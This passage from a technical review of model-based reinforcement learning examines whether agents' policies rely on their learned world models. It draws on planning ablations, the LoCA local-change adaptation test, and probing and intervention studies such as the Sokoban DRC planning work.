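| Meta-World (robot arm), success | 84% | 82% | 87% |
| MyoSuite (simulated muscles), success | 40% | 18% | 35% |
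| ManiSkill2 (robot manipulation), success | 65% | 48% | 19% |

Planning made almost no difference on Meta-World but a large one on DMControl. The ManiSkill2 figures are too uncertain to support much of a conclusion, because their intervals extend around 50 percentage points either way.

TD-MPC2 probably loses more than MuZero when planning is switched off because its policy does not learn to copy the planner. The policy learns from experience that the planner collected, but it is trained to choose actions that the value function scores highly. In *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that this policy performed about as well as the planner when a simulated walker had to run. On harder tasks, where a humanoid or a dog had to run, the policy improved little while the planner performed well. When they instead had the policy imitate the planner throughout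 training, the policy became much better, and so did the planner, which drew candidates from it.

In MuZero, a small loss after switching off the search therefore partly reflects how well the policy has learned to imitate it. Imitation doesn't always work this well, as the DMControl results show. Goh and colleagues' network imitated a planner that had finished training, and they note that the network cannot recover from states the planner's demonstrations did not cover. *MODIP* (2026), which pairs a planner with a diffusion policy (one that generates actions by gradually removing noise), also reports that learning from the planner improved the policy, and that planning still helped in several of the harder settings.

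According to *TD-M(PC)²* (2025), planning has a theoretical advantage over acting greedily on value estimates, because looking $H$ steps ahead reduces the agent's dependence on the accuracy of those estimates by at least a factor of $\gamma^{H-1}$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and three steps, the guaranteed reduction is only about 2%, so the bound can't explain gains as large as those on DMControl. The paper also warns that the underlying policy may remain poor because the value function persistently overestimates.

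Even where planning helps, the agent may not need it at every step. Goh and colleagues used the imitating network in familiar states and called the planner only when the latent state looked unusual. At one threshold, this gave a return of 823 on DMControl, about the same as full planning, in less than half the time per step.

### Does better prediction lead to better planning?

If model errors limit planning, a more accurate model should help. Cheung and He (2026) tested this in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* using LeWM, a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) that predicts its own next latent state. Prediction errors are hard to compare between JEPAs because each model learns its own scale for the latent states.

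To measure the errors in physical units, Cheung and He trained a decoder to recover the positions and angles of objects from the codes of real observations. They then froze the decoder, applied it to the predicted codes, and compared the results with the true next state. The decoder also makes some error on the codes of the real next observations, so only the additional error on predicted codes is due to the predictor.

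They improved released models by training them for five more epochs, repeating this with three random seeds. They used the same planner throughout to reach goals on the same 50 test problems. The table shows results for PushT, a block-pushing task, averaged over the seeds.

| Extra epochs | Change in one-step error | Planning success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 90.0% |
| 1 | −32.0% | 94.4% |
| 3 | −37.9% | 94.2% |
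| 5 | −39.7% | 94.7% |

After the first epoch, the error kept falling but planning success hardly changed. Across the 15 models from the first epoch onwards, the correlation between error and success was −0.010. A ceiling on the task doesn't seem to explain this, because success still had room to improve on problems where the block started in a position that was rare in the training data. On those problems, success rose from 80.0% to 89.2% in the first epoch and was 87.5% after the fifth.

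Results also differed between environments. In TwoRoom, a doorway navigation task, one-step error fell by 93% and planning success changed by −0.7 percentage points, with an interval from −4.2 to +3.1. In PushT, error fell by 40% and planning success rose by 4.9 points. Percentage reductions in error are not really comparable across such different tasks, so the PushT series is better evidence than the comparison between environments.

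A modest relationship could have gone undetected despite the near-zero correlation, because a single evaluation could not resolve differences smaller than about four to seven points and planning success varied very little after the first epoch. The first epoch improved both prediction and planning, which suggests that accuracy matters up to a point. Still, the results are a reason not to rank models by small differences in one-step error. For that measure, each prediction starts from a real observation in familiar data, whereas a planner feeds predictions back into the model and may try unfamiliar actions. Cheung and He did not measure errors over longer rollouts, and they tested one small model with one planner.

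An auxiliary loss for predicting physical state reduced the one-step error in TwoRoom by 92%, but in the control, the same amount of ordinary training reduced it by 93%.

A planner must also recognise which predicted outcome is best. *Beyond Visual Quality* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studied a robot policy that predicts an image of the outcome along with each action. In a set of recorded situations, picking whichever of 16 sampled actions actually turned out best would have raised success from 68.9% to 79.2%. When the robot chose by scoring the predictions, its success rate in full runs went from 65.9% to at most 66.8%, which could be chance.

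### Policies built to depend on the model

A designer can feed a model's predictions to the policy and let training determine how the policy uses them, instead of writing the planning procedure by hand. Weber, Racanière and colleagues (2017) built such an agent, I2A, in *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. For each available action, a model trained in advance predicts what would happen if the agent took that action and then continued for a few steps. A recurrent network compresses each imagined trajectory into a list of numbers. The policy receives these lists along with features from an ordinary network whose only input is the real observation.

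This lets the policy use the predictions or rely entirely on the ordinary features. To check whether the predictions mattered, Weber and colleagues trained a control agent with the same architecture but replaced the model with one that returned the current observation. On Sokoban, I2A solved 85% of levels, while the control did far worse. A standard agent without the imagination component solved less than 60%, and a larger version solved 70%.

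The control was important because the architecture alone can improve the score. In the regular version of MiniPacman, the standard agent scored 192, I2A scored 859 and the control scored 919, so the extra network and computation explained the whole gain. In a version that rewarded hunting ghosts, the control scored 33 and I2A scored 334, so the content of the predictions helped. But each agent was trained separately, so these scores don't show how a trained I2A's actions would change if someone altered its predictions.

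I2A performed about as well in Sokoban with a poor model as with a good one. Weber and colleagues trained a smaller model that predicted levels with missing and duplicated objects, and its errors accumulated at each step. The I2A agent using this model finished slightly ahead of the original, possibly by chance. An agent that chose actions from the predicted returns, without a learned way of interpreting the trajectories, did much worse with the poor model than with the good one. I2A presumably learned to disregard the later, less reliable parts of each trajectory.

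Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019), in *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, made it harder for the policy to work without its model. With observational dropout, the policy receives the real observation at each step with probability $p$, and otherwise receives the model's output, computed from the previous observation (real or generated) and the last action. The policy receives no label showing which kind of observation it has been given.

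With no prediction loss, training adjusts the policy and the model together to increase reward, so the model learns to predict only if that helps the agent act. A prediction head trained only on prediction errors, by contrast, learns to predict whether or not the policy uses it. Because a reactive policy no longer receives the observations it needs, this setup also rewards the policy for using the model, which ordinary reward often does not.

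When the task was to swing up a pole and balance it on a cart, the agent succeeded while seeing only 10% of observations, and about half the time with 5%. In a car-racing game, it could still drive around the track while seeing only 30% of the frames. When $p$, the probability of seeing each observation, was high, the agent could solve the pole task without its model, and the model never learned the dynamics.

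To test how accurate the models were, Freeman and colleagues trained new policies entirely inside them and then ran these policies in the real environment. The best models for the pole task came from agents that had seen about 3 to 5% of observations. Policies trained in them could swing up the real pole but balanced it only briefly. In one model, the pole came to rest at a tilt instead of upright. This error did the original agent little harm, because balancing is easy and an occasional real observation was enough to correct it. The model had better captured the swing-up, which is the difficult part. Some of these models produced better policies than a model of the same size trained explicitly to predict, but that advantage disappeared when the explicitly trained model was ten times as wide.

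In a grid world where the agent collected apples and avoided fires, a typical model reliably predicted only the results of moving down or right, which was enough for the task. The car-racing model predicted small shifts of the car relative to the road and some upcoming turns. It also predicted a turn that wasn't there, and the error lasted until the next real frame corrected it.

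## Behaviour after the environment changes

In an unchanging environment, an agent can score well without consulting its model because it has already learned which actions lead to reward. MuZero often still scored well when Hamrick and colleagues switched off its search. A more demanding test is to change one fact about the world and let the agent discover the change in only one place. An agent that chooses by working out consequences should then change its choices elsewhere too, while one that repeats previously rewarded actions should change them only after trying those actions again.

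### Outcome devaluation

The test comes from research on animal learning. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and also gave them a second food regardless of what they did. They then taught some rats an aversion to the lever's food and a control group an aversion to the other food. When the rats could press the lever again, but it no longer delivered food, those with an aversion to the lever's food pressed less than the controls.

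No food appeared in the final test, so the rats could not learn during it that pressing now led to something unpleasant. They had to combine two facts they had learned separately: pressing produces this food, and this food is now bad. The control group rules out the possibility that acquiring an aversion to anything makes rats press less.

Psychologists call this procedure outcome devaluation. Schulz and Scheuber (2026) explain in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* that a goal-directed action stops when its outcome becomes worthless, while a habit continues because a cue triggers it whatever the outcome is worth. Long training tends to turn a rat's actions into habits, but Schulz and Scheuber report that five attempts to produce habits in healthy people this way failed.

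An animal that keeps pressing a lever for food may still have learned that the food is bad. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1, but enhanced by D2, receptor antagonists*, rats kept pressing for a food that had made them ill but visited the food tray less often, so the food's new value still affected some of their behaviour.

A change in a reward's value can also fail to affect the earlier steps in a sequence. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for sugar water. Some rats received an illness-inducing injection straight after drinking the sugar water, and others received it six hours later. In a test without reward, the rats injected straight after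 drinking performed the second action less than the others, but both groups performed the first action about equally often. In a second experiment, letting the rats taste the sugar water again before the test reduced the first action too.

### The LoCA test

For artificial agents, van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, designed the Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) test. The environment has two end points on opposite sides. At first T1 pays 4 and T2 pays 2, and nothing else pays. In a grid of 25 by 4 cells with a discount factor of $\gamma=0.97$, an agent $d_1$ steps from T1 and $d_2$ steps from T2 should head for T1 if

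$$4\gamma^{d_1}>2\gamma^{d_2}\iff d_1-d_2<\frac{\ln 2}{-\ln\gamma}\approx 22.8$$

This holds almost everywhere in the grid. When T1's reward drops to 1, the same calculation favours T2 unless T2 is at least 23 steps further away than T1. A change in one place thus reverses the right choice nearly everywhere. The test has three phases:

1. The agent trains in the whole environment, with T1 paying 4, until what it has learned stops changing.
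2. T1 now pays 1. The agent starts every episode in a small zone around T1 that it cannot leave, so it experiences nothing else.
3. The agent trains in the whole environment again, with T1 still paying 1. At regular intervals, the experimenters pause training and measure how often it reaches T2 from the middle.

An agent that plans well with an updated model should go to T2 from the first evaluation onwards. The LoCA regret measures how far an agent falls short of this:

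$$\text{regret}=\sum_i(1-f_i)\,\Delta$$

Here $f_i$ is the fraction of runs that reach T2 in evaluation $i$, and $\Delta$ is the number of training steps between evaluations. If an agent is evaluated every 500 steps and reaches T2 in none of the runs at the first evaluation, half at the second, and all at every later one, its regret is 750.

The table shows regret, in thousands of steps, for learning the changed task from scratch and for the LoCA test. Sarsa(λ) is a model-free method that learns action values directly from experience.

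| Method | From scratch | LoCA |
|---|---|---|
| Sarsa(λ) | 30.1 | 14.9 |
| Sarsa(λ), irrelevant variable added | 56.8 | 26.3 |
| Learned model, full planning | 7.3 | 0 |
| Learned model, full planning, larger irrelevant variable added | 33.0 | 0 |
| Learned model, one value update per step | 10.3 | 1.7 |

The irrelevant variable simulates a poor encoder by making the agent treat equivalent situations as different. Removing it almost halved Sarsa's LoCA regret but did not bring it near zero. The planning agent with the poor encoder learned from scratch no faster than plain Sarsa, yet it adapted immediately when the environment changed. The better features that an auxiliary prediction loss is meant to supply can therefore speed up relearning without enabling an agent to adapt immediately.

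Van Seijen and colleagues then tested MuZero on Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must climb a hill. T1 was at the top and T2 was at the bottom, where the car had to be almost at rest. With its best settings, MuZero had a regret of 2,240 steps, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa(λ). When trained from scratch, the same version of MuZero learned more slowly than Sarsa(λ), so its advantage came from what it had learned before the change. But its regret was still above zero on a simple task, and doubling the simulations per move to 100 made little difference.

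### When a correct model is not enough

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues simplified the test in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022). They measured the average return during the second phase, mostly from starting points across the whole environment, and checked only whether it was close to the best possible return.

They began with three agents that look ahead with a learned model when choosing actions and also use it to recalculate the value of one state at every step:

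- The first has a one-step model and recalculates the value of a randomly chosen state.
- The second has the same kind of model but recalculates only the value of its current state.
- The third chooses states at random, but its model predicts two steps ahead from the first action alone.

All three agents learned the original task about equally well, but only the first passed the test. The second agent's model learned the new reward, but the agent was stuck near T1 and never recalculated the values of distant states. The third agent's model predicted where the agent would be in two steps, which depends on the agent's second action. It learned these predictions while the agent was heading for T1, so they were wrong in distant states. Sarsa kept going to T1 and collecting a reward of 1. Both failing agents did worse, because they mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing.

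Wan and colleagues did not retest MuZero, but they offered an explanation for its earlier result. While the agent is confined near T1, the stored search values that MuZero trains on do not change for distant states. Searching before each move can't fully make up for this, because a search with 50 simulations looks at most 50 steps ahead, and reaching an end point in Mountain Car takes around 80 to 120. Beyond the steps it can search, MuZero depends on its old values, even if its model predicts the new reward correctly.

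### Stale and forgotten models

Wan and colleagues tested two deep-learning agents, PlaNet and DreamerV2. PlaNet searches for a good action sequence in its model before each move, and DreamerV2 is the predecessor of DreamerV3. Both controlled a two-jointed arm from images, in a task where two targets in opposite corners replaced the end points, and both failed.

The cause was that neither keeping nor discarding old data worked. Both agents train their models on a replay buffer, a store of past experience. If the buffer kept everything, it still held many samples in which T1 gave a reward of 4, so the model overestimated T1's reward. If the experimenters emptied the buffer at the change, the model predicted T1's reward correctly but no longer predicted rewards correctly elsewhere, because all the new data came from near T1.

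One simpler agent avoided both problems. Wan and colleagues modified linear Dyna, which learns a linear model and plans with it, to plan from states it had encountered. Its features were sparse, so learning about one state hardly affected predictions about others. It adapted almost perfectly in Mountain Car, even when some of its actions had random effects, but a version with neural networks did not.

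*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) introduced a replay buffer that changed the result for deep agents. The method trains a small network to place states close together if one action leads from one to the other. When a new experience arrives and the buffer already holds enough from nearby states, the buffer deletes the oldest of those. New data from around T1 thus replace old data from the same area, while data from elsewhere stay in the buffer. For PlaNet and DreamerV2, which train on whole sequences, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues kept the sequences but stopped training on the outdated rewards.

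With this buffer, PlaNet, DreamerV2 and a neural-network version of Dyna all came close to the best possible return after the change. DreamerV2's model predicted a reward of about 1 at T1. With a large ordinary buffer, it had predicted about 2.5. With a small one, it had also predicted about 1 but had forgotten T2.

T2 gives a reward of 2, so an agent that relied fully on a model predicting 2.5 at T1 would keep going to T1. DreamerV2's earlier failure is therefore what one would expect if it did depend on its model and the model was out of date. PlaNet's recovery is cleaner evidence because PlaNet plans with its model before every move, whereas for DreamerV2 the new buffer also changed the situations from which the policy's imagined training starts.

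These tests are now dated, and they covered only changes in reward, in environments that were easy to explore. In the arm task, a target was about 25 actions away on average. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues warn that longer tasks may also require better planning.

### Related tests in 2026

The survey *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) still bases its discussion of LoCA on the 2022 experiments. Newer work has tested DreamerV3 on related changes. In *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, Yang (2026) doubled gravity for a simulated walker. The agent that kept all its old data settled at a return of about 256, while one that kept only recent data reached 459. With a milder change in gravity, discarding old data left the agent at about 716 instead of 900. *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that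 keeping only recent data lowered the return from 936 to 735 when nothing changed. These experiments confirm that stale data can hold an agent back, but the walker experiences the new physics wherever it goes, so it doesn't have to work out what a change in one place implies for another.

Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, found the opposite of DreamerV2's problem. DreamerV3 learned four small gridworld tasks one after another and kept all its experience. By the end, its score on one earlier task had fallen to between 0.25 and 0.51 in three runs, below the pass mark of 0.6. Yet its world model still distinguished rewarding from unrewarding moments in that task as well as it had just after DreamerV3 learned the task.

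Nijjer then froze the model and retrained only the actor on imagined experience, without new steps in the real environment. The usual reinforcement learning failed in all three runs. Training the actor to imitate the quarter of imagined trajectories that the model rated highest succeeded in all three, with scores of 0.85 to 0.92. The model therefore still contained what the actor needed. But the encoder's features had drifted, which may partly explain why the actor lost the skill. The experiment also used only one small agent and simple tasks.

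### Telling a stale model from an unused one

An agent that keeps going to T1 may have a wrong model, or a correct one that doesn't guide its choices. Its behaviour is the same in both cases, so the experimenter also has to check what the model predicts, as Wan and colleagues did with maps of predicted reward. The next step is to correct any errors in the model and see whether the agent still goes to T1.

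| Model's predictions | Agent's choice once they are correct | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| T1 still pays more than T2 | Changes to T2 | Stale model |
| T1 pays 1, but T2's reward is missing | Changes to T2 | Forgotten model |
| Wrong in either way | Stays with T1 | Wrong model that is also unused |
| Already correct | Stays with T1 | Unused model, or too little planning |

The correct predictions must include the route to T2 as well as the rewards. For an agent like DreamerV2, the experimenter must also continue imagined training after the correction, because the model affects the policy only through that training.

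Checking what the agent knew beforehand also helps to distinguish a failure to update from a failure to learn. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026), a benchmark in which agents record what they learn, followed 487 cases where the agent had correctly recorded every relation that later needed updating.

Successful adaptation is also ambiguous evidence that a policy uses a world model. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues' claim that adapting in this way is impossible without an internal world model seems too strong. Suppose an agent has learned one policy that leads to T1 and another that leads to T2, and has stored how likely each is to get there and how soon. This is roughly the idea of successor features, which the 2026 survey describes. From a state 12 steps from both ends, with $\gamma=0.97$, the policies are worth about 2.8 and 1.4. When T1's reward drops to 1, the first policy's value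 falls to about 0.7, and the agent can switch to the second without simulating any steps. One could call the stored predictions a kind of world model, but they don't specify which state follows each action.

Ordinary Q-learning could also pass in principle if it deleted outdated steps and kept replaying the remaining stored steps from the whole environment. Each replayed step would carry the new value one state further back. Van Seijen and colleagues note that very different internal processes can produce similar behaviour.

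An experimenter could test whether a successful agent uses its model by corrupting the model's predictions about the route to T2, keeping everything else fixed, and seeing whether the agent turns away. Schulz and Scheuber propose a similar experiment, not yet run, for an agent that keeps working for a worthless outcome. They would first test whether the agent knows which response earns which outcome, then silence the pathway that links the cue directly to the response. If the agent has this knowledge and stops working once the pathway is silenced, a habit was overriding what it knew. If its knowledge is poor and silencing the pathway doesn't help, the poor knowledge is the problem. Silencing the habit pathway requires separating it from the rest of the agent, which may be difficult when both share an encoder.

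## Probes and interventions inside the policy network

An experimenter who wants to silence a pathway or corrupt a single prediction first has to find where the network represents it, usually with a probe. The experimenter freezes the network, runs it in many situations, and records the features at some layer along with the true value of a quantity, such as a ball's position. The experimenter then trains the probe, a simple classifier or regression, to predict the quantity from the features. If the probe succeeds in new situations, the features encode the quantity in a form that a later layer could easily read.

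A probe can decode information from a layer even if no later layer reads it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that a probe may pick up something merely correlated with its target, and that a flexible enough probe can reach high accuracy by exploiting noise. Researchers therefore compare a probe with others trained on raw observations, on an untrained network's features or on shuffled labels. These checks can expose a misleading probe, but they can't show whether the policy uses the information that a probe decodes.

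Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, found that robot policies can encode a written instruction without acting on it. They kept a simulated scene fixed and changed the instruction to name a different object within reach. Four policies, two of them world action models (which learn to predict video along with actions), went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and for the newly named one in at most 13%. Yet a linear probe identified the newly named object almost perfectly in the two policies they tested it on.

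The probe's success is not surprising, because it read features of the instruction's own words. But the information was certainly in the network, and it rarely determined what the robot picked up. Many robot datasets pair each scene with a single target, so a policy can learn to infer the task from the scene alone.

A poor probe result can mislead too. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image networks that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the features at the objects' positions flipped the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the features at those positions, but replacing them no longer affected the answer.

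### Changing a feature and watching the action

An intervention tests use directly. A common version works as follows:

1. Train a probe on the frozen network and take its weight vector, scaled to length 1, as the direction $\hat w$ along which the features encode the quantity.
2. Work out which action the policy should choose if it uses the quantity and the quantity had a different value.
3. Run the policy and, at the chosen layer, replace the features $h$ with $h'=h+\alpha\hat w$, where $\alpha$ sets the size of the change.
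4. Let the rest of the network run as usual and record the action.
5. Repeat this from the same situation with a random direction of the same length, and compare how often the predicted action appears.

The random-direction control matters because any large enough disturbance may change the action. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) also calls for a control that changes nothing and one that pushes towards the wrong target.

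Another approach is to erase the information. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes amnesic probing, a 2021 method that removes the directions from which a probe can read a property and measures how behaviour changes. As a control, the same number of random directions is removed. The method's developers found that probe accuracy did not correlate with how important a property was to the task.

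The predicted action in step 2 matters as much as the control. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence, one policy still succeeded at the original task 64.9% of the time, down from 98.2%. An experimenter who checked only whether behaviour changed might have concluded that this policy follows its instructions.

Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, ran the full test on small recurrent policies. Each task contains a hidden machine that moves between a few states as it receives symbols. The agent sees every symbol, chooses about half of them, and earns a reward if the machine finishes in an accepting state. Because the machine is known, Allchin could calculate how the agent's choice should change if the agent believed the machine was in another state.

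In seven policies that had learned the state with the help of an auxiliary loss, editing the features produced the predicted action in 32% to 68% of cases, compared with 0% to 21% for random directions of the same size. Policies trained on reward alone gave mixed results on a task where the sequence had to end in 101. A probe could read the state well, but the predicted action appeared in anything from 4% to 47% of cases across five training runs, against 4% to 7% for random directions. Two of the five runs were no better than random. Whether a policy uses what it encodes can thus vary between runs of the same training procedure. (These policies were already known to act poorly, so comparing them with the other seven doesn't show what the auxiliary loss contributed.)

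### Unnatural activations and redundant copies

An edit can put the network into a state that no real input would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. Four features feed three hidden units, each of which outputs zero unless its input is positive. The network adds up the three outputs and assigns the input to class A if the sum is above zero, and to class B otherwise. The intervention to turn B into A is a common kind: adding the difference between the two classes' average features.

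| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first example | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second example | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, both examples | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first example, edited | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second example, edited | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits produce the expected answer. But the first works only through unit 3, which no natural input activates, so it shows nothing about how the network normally recognises class A. When Grant and colleagues moved the edited features to the nearest mixture of natural class A features, neither edit changed the decision.

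Grant and colleagues also found that three common intervention methods shifted the features of real networks away from their natural distribution. The results can still be right, since a shift can be harmless if it doesn't affect later layers. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that harmful and harmless shifts are hard to tell apart in a real network, because nobody knows in advance which interventions succeed for the right reason. Grant and colleagues recommend testing each edit in many contexts and reporting how far it moves the features.

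Redundant copies cause the opposite mistake. Suppose an encoder stores a ball's velocity twice, as $z_2$ and $z_3$, and the policy goes right if $d=2z_1-0.5z_2-0.5z_3$ is positive. With $z_1=0.5$ and both copies at 0.8, $d$ is 0.2 and the policy goes right. Raising only $z_2$ to 1.1 lowers $d$ to 0.05, and the action stays the same. Raising both copies to 1.1 lowers $d$ to $-0.1$, and the policy goes left. An experimenter who had found only one copy would miss that the policy uses velocity. A null result is therefore weaker evidence than a positive one, unless the experimenter has checked that no probe can still recover the old value from the edited network.

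### A plan in an agent with no prediction head

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough use of these methods on a reinforcement-learning policy. The policy is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a recurrent agent that plays Sokoban, in which it must push four boxes onto four targets on an 8 by 8 board. Boxes can't be pulled, so a bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent has no world model or prediction head. Its memory is laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for each square in each of three layers, and it updates this memory three times before every move. Bush and colleagues call each update a tick.

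One hypothesis was that an agent planning in Sokoban would track, for each square, the direction from which it will next step onto the square and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Each has five possible values, the four directions and "never". A linear probe with only 160 weights was trained to predict each value from the 32 numbers in the agent's memory for that square. These probes did far better than probes given the raw board, and adding the memory of the eight surrounding squares hardly helped.

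The correct labels came from what the agent later did, so the features predict the agent's own behaviour and its effect on the boxes. This alone isn't evidence of planning. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) makes the same point about language models, where information about the future may be readable just because it helps with the current prediction.

When Bush and colleagues drew the decoded directions on the board, they usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Several paths grew at a time over successive ticks, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The agent also revised its paths. In one level, the first path took a box down a short corridor, where the box would have blocked the agent's way. A few ticks later, a longer path had replaced the first. These are selected examples, many from levels designed to make plans easy to see, so they are only suggestive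 evidence that the agent evaluates its plans.

#### Rerouting the agent

The interventions provide stronger evidence. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. In one set the agent itself had to travel to the boxes, and in the other it had to push a box to a target. To make the agent take the long route, they changed its memory in two ways:

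- At every step, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route.
- At the start of the long route, they added the vector for the direction that leads along it, until the agent had made that move.

An intervention counted as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The control interventions used vectors from untrained probes, scaled to a similar length. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over five sets of probes.

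| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reroute the agent, trained probes | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Reroute the agent, random vectors | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Reroute a box, trained probes | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Reroute a box, random vectors | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

Random vectors sent the agent the long way in around 30% of cases in five of the six comparisons, so a 30% success rate with trained probes would have been no better than random. The random results also varied a lot between sets of vectors. The evidence is strongest for boxes in the third layer, where the gap between trained probes and random vectors is 76 points, and weakest for boxes in the first layer. The 200 levels of each kind came from only 25 designs, which Bush and colleagues rotated and reflected.

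In the examples shown, marking every square of the short route with "never" also changed the decoded plan for the rest of the board to match the new route. This suggests that the intervention changed the agent's plan rather than simply making it avoid the marked squares.

#### More time to think

If the agent plans by repeated computation, extra computation should improve its plan. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of an episode, which gave it 15 extra ticks of computation. The decoded plan increasingly matched the agent's later behaviour over those ticks.

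They then tested saved copies of the agent from the first 50 million steps of training. Copies whose plans were easier to decode also solved more additional puzzles, out of 1,000, when given the pause. Many things improve during training, so this correlation is weaker evidence than the interventions.

Other studies of DRC agents in Sokoban support the result. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) also found a representation of plans and examined its causal role. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reports that showing the network the first observation ten times before it moved raised its solve rate by 4.7%. It also reports that many individual memory channels directly represent the tendency to move in a particular direction.

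Sokoban is a favourable case because it is deterministic, the agent sees the whole board, and the DRC's memory has the same layout as the board. Bush and colleagues found some evidence of planning in another architecture and another game, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

Still, this agent acts on predictions of where the boxes will go, although it has no module designed to make them. Fang and Stachenfeld's agent has such a module but never uses it when choosing a move. An engineer who looked only at the named parts of the two networks would be wrong about which agent acts on predictions.

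### Interventions on the world model itself

Interventions can also show that a world model uses its own features, which is different from showing that the policy uses them. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) probed two world models trained on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS turns each frame into 16 tokens and predicts the next tokens with a transformer, while DIAMOND generates the next frame by removing noise from an image.

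In Breakout, a linear probe of IRIS explained 85% of the variation in the ball's horizontal position and 58% in its vertical position, and the figures for DIAMOND were similar. Probes of the raw pixels failed completely on the ball, so the models had learned to represent its position. The probes of the models also recovered the paddle's position and the score almost perfectly, but this is less informative because probes of the raw pixels did too.

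Zhang then shifted the features in one layer of IRIS along the probes' directions and measured how much the predicted next-token probabilities changed. Larger shifts produced larger changes, with a correlation of at least 0.96 for every quantity. Zhang concludes that the model uses these representations.

The experiment measured the world model's forecast and involved no policy, so it is not evidence about a policy. In both systems, the policy is a separate network that learns from imagined experience, so the ball's position could affect every predicted frame without affecting any action the trained policy takes in the real game.

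The result is limited even as evidence about the model. Zhang did not compare the probes' directions with random directions of the same length, and a larger push in almost any direction that the later layers respond to would change the forecast more. The measurement also doesn't show whether the predicted ball moved as the edit implied. Zhang acknowledges that shifting features along a single direction is a coarse intervention.

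### What reward and prediction each preserve

Probes are better suited to showing what information a training objective puts into the features. The 2026 study *Reward, or the Observation Stream?* used them this way on a simulated jet engine whose true condition is known. The engine wears slowly, and dust and deposits build up on its parts and mask the wear. The agent sees only noisy sensor readings and can clear the deposits through maintenance.

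An encoder trained on reward with PPO tracked the engine's deposits, which the policy has to react to, but discarded its wear. A JEPA encoder, trained to predict, recovered the wear better but was insensitive to the deposits.

Training the encoder to predict, freezing it and then training PPO on top matched ordinary PPO on the default reward and preserved more information about engine wear. Since the extra information didn't raise the reward, the policy may well not use it, although only an intervention could confirm that. The information could still help an engineer predict when the engine will fail, or be useful for a later task with a different reward.

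Allchin's experiments with hidden machines show that a prediction loss helps recover the true state only if the observations contain information about it. In one task, the machine tracks the remainder when a binary number is divided by five. Allchin added a symbol to each observation that revealed the machine's state with some probability and was otherwise noise, then trained the agent to predict the symbol before seeing it. When the symbol was always noise, the prediction target carried no information about the state.

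When the state was revealed 10% of the time, agents that saw it but had no prediction loss reached 90% of the best possible success rate. Adding the loss raised this to only 93%, but on sequences longer than those in training, it raised the figure from 61% to 80%. A probe also read the state more accurately in agents trained with the loss. The policy needs the remainder to act well, whereas it does not need the engine's wear.

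### Forecasting what an agent will do

A world model that the policy ignores can still be useful to someone watching the agent. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) compares two ways of forecasting an agent's next five moves in Sokoban. One trains a predictor on the agent's internal states. The other runs the agent's policy inside a learned world model and gives the predictor the result.

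The study used four agents. MuZero and Thinker plan with a world model, DRC seems to plan without one, and IMPALA, which is model-free, shows no sign of planning. The study also trained a world model alongside DRC and another alongside IMPALA, but neither agent's policy used its world model to choose actions.

Given the current state and action, the predictor got all five of MuZero's next moves right 40% of the time. This rose to 87% when it also received the imagined trajectory that MuZero's search had visited most often. The internal activations of DRC and IMPALA improved predictions only moderately. Simulation worked very well for these two agents, and even beat forecasts based on the planners' own plans, because the world model was close to the real game.

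The ranking changed when Chung and colleagues made the world model worse by shrinking it, having the game randomly ignore a quarter of the agent's actions, or showing the agent's position inaccurately. Action forecasts based on the planners' plans generally lost less accuracy than those based on simulation. A planner still tends to follow its plan when the model behind it is poor, but a policy running in a bad simulator meets situations it never saw in training and may behave in ways it never would in the real game.

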